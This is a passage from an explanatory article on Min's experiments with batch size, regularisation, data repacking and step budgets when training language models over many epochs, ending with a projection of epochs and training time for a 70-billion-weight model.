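Min attributes the difference to gradient noise, which would act as a regulariser with small batches. This is an inference from the loss curves, since the comparison changes the batch size and not the noise alone. Weight decay may also contribute. AdamW applies it once per update, in proportion to the learning rate, so a large batch gets less decay per epoch at the same settings. At the best settings found, batches of 512 got only about a quarter as much decay per epoch as batches of 64. The search allowed stronger decay for the large batch but did not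 select it. However, it moved between neighbouring settings and may have missed a better combination.

Batches of 16 overfitted more than batches of 64, reaching a lower training loss but a higher validation loss, which may seem odd if noise prevents overfitting. Min attributes this to the extra updates, which eventually fit the training text too closely. The learning rates suggest a further reason. When noise dominates, an Adam step is roughly η (the learning rate) long whatever the batch size B, so the variance of the random movement over an epoch is proportional to η²/B. The best learning rates were 0.0005 for batches of 16 and 0.001 for batches of 64, which give exactly the same η²/B. At the best learning rates for batches of 512, η²/B was half as large after 8 epochs and an eighth as large after 12. By this rough measure, batches of 16 had no more noise than batches of 64, and batches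 of 512 had much less.

Min's results might also depend on Adam's β₂, which Min kept at 0.95 for every batch size rather than tuning it. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, calculated how Adam's averaging constants, β₁ and β₂, affect its tendency to move towards sharp or flat regions. According to their theory, β₂ should be close to β₁ with large batches and much higher with small ones, and their small overfitting experiments with language models support both predictions. A higher β₂ might have reduced overfitting with batches of 16 and 32, in which case the best batch size could be even smaller than 64.

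### Changing how the text repeats

Other regularisers can partly replace small batches. A training program joins documents together and cuts the result into sequences of equal length. Min compared three ways of doing this over many epochs: keeping the same batches in the same order, shuffling the sequences into new batches each epoch, and repacking, which shuffles the documents and cuts new sequences each epoch. With repacking, a document has different neighbours each time.

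Min also changed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Many programs exempt them from weight decay, and some use one shared table for reading and predicting tokens while others use two. These are the results for the model with 1.5 billion weights:

| Recipe | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same batches every epoch | 3.011 | 3.205 | 0.194 |
| Shuffled sequences | 2.977 | 3.124 | 0.147 |
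| Repacked documents | 2.971 | 3.064 | 0.093 |
| Repacked, with embedding decay | 2.951 | 3.050 | 0.099 |
| Repacked, with embedding decay and a shared table | 2.946 | 3.030 | 0.084 |

The full recipe reduced the difference from 0.147 to 0.084, and repacking accounted for most of the reduction. Embedding decay helped both batch sizes about equally. Chai and Xiong also found that the order of the text matters, since repeating one portion several times before moving on to the next could raise the loss considerably, even though the model trained on each token equally often.

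With the new recipe, the best batch size rose from 64 to 128 for the two smaller models and stayed at 64 for the largest. This supports the view that small batches act as a regulariser, because they should then matter less when other regularisers are present. The best number of epochs also rose, from 20 to 32 for the largest model and from 112 to 240 for the smallest.

Min then tried to directly give large batches the noise of small ones. Adding structured noise to the gradients caused repeated spikes. Neither shrinking the batch during training nor training several copies of the model and averaging their weights gave a better combination of speed and loss.

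The most promising method was DiLoCo, in which groups of processors each take 32 steps on their own smaller batches before combining their changes. It improved accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, by 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points. Its validation loss was slightly lower than with ordinary large batches in the shortest comparison, but higher in the longest, at 3.128 compared with 3.091 for batches of 512. Min does not list the gradient penalty that let Geiping and colleagues match SGD on images, so it is unclear whether the penalty would work for repeated text.

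### Short and long deadlines

The best small-batch run takes far longer than the best large-batch run. An epoch of 1 billion tokens takes about 3,800 steps with batches of 64 and 480 with batches of 512. Min's results with shuffled sequences show how the 1.5-billion-weight model does when both batch sizes have the same number of steps available:

| Steps available | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512, best loss so far |
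|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 3.397 (1 epoch) | 3.124 (8 epochs) |
| 7,600 | 3.230 (2 epochs) | 3.124 |
| 15,300 | 3.108 (4 epochs) | 3.124 |
| 30,500 | 3.029 (8 epochs) | 3.124 |
| 76,300 | 2.977 (20 epochs) | 3.124 |

With a budget of only a few thousand steps, the large batch does much better because it processes eight times as much text. With more steps, it starts to overfit, while the small batch keeps improving and overtakes it before step 15,300. A fixed number of steps normally favours large batches, so this is strong evidence that something other than speed limits them here.

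Better regularisation delays the point at which the small batch overtakes the large one. With the full recipe, batches of 512 reach 3.030 after 28 epochs, or about 13,400 steps. Batches of 64 are still at 3.102 after 15,300 steps and overtake the larger batches only by step 30,500, when they reach 3.020. Here overfitting limits how large a batch can usefully be, which in turn limits training speed because smaller batches need more steps.

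Min treats the number of graphics processors (GPUs) and the available time as separate limits. Each GPU handles a fixed number of sequences, so a larger batch uses more GPUs. With time for about 8,000 steps, the best result for the largest model came from a large batch on 64 GPUs. With time for about 32,000 steps, a small batch on 16 GPUs did better than larger batches on more GPUs. Enlarging the batch to use every available GPU can therefore make the model worse, even when there is a deadline.

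The spare GPUs could train separate models with small batches at the same time, and the models' outputs could then be averaged, as in the experiments of Kim and colleagues. Min set this option aside because several models take more computation to run than one. But Kim and colleagues also trained a single model with 300 million weights to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the group's improvement. Averaging is therefore a plausible way to use many processors without a larger batch, although training the single model adds a second stage.

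### A projection for a much larger model

To see what the best recipe might require at the scale of commercial models, Min fitted two formulas to the results. For a model with N weights and U different tokens, the number of epochs E and the batch size B in sequences are

E = 37.64 · (N/10⁹)^(−0.6986) · (U/10⁹)^0.5111

B = 101.8 · (N/10⁹)^(−0.1358) · (U/10⁹)^0.3574

For a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, they give about 214 epochs and batches of about 1,536 sequences. Each batch then contains 6.29 million tokens, so the run takes

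214 × 10 trillion / 6.29 million ≈ 340 million steps

At an estimated 2.1 seconds per step, training would last about 22.6 years on 6,144 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

The projection is for a model 47 times as large as the largest one Min trained, and a stock of text more than 3,000 times as large. The formula for epochs summarises nine fitted curves. The formula for batch size uses twelve observations, and its typical error is about 29% even for those. The time per step comes from a simulation of the hardware. Min presents the result as an illustration, and it does not reliably forecast the number of epochs or the training time.

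The formulas also imply that more text makes the time problem worse. For a given model, the number of steps is proportional to EU/B, which grows as U^1.15. Training on a hundred times as much text would take about 200 times as many steps, compared with about 11 times in single-pass training at the critical batch size. The range of the data is narrow, but the trend is plausible because a larger body of text can also be repeated more times before the model overfits.

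More GPUs can speed up each step without changing the batch. In Min's simulation, splitting the 70-billion-weight model over eight times as many GPUs makes a step 3.75 times as fast, and splitting it over more does not speed it up further. Even at that speed, the run would last six years. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training for more than about nine months is not worthwhile, given how quickly hardware and algorithms improve. Nine months would allow about 7 epochs at 2.1 seconds per step, or 27 at the faster speed.

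The 22.6 years are the time needed to get within 0.001 of the lowest loss. Stopping earlier might raise the loss only slightly, because the last part of training brings little improvement. With the full recipe and batches of 64, Min's largest model had a loss of 2.967 after 16 epochs, 2.950 after 24 and 2.946 after 32. Halving the training time therefore raised the loss by only 0.021, much less than the 0.084 added by using batches of 512.
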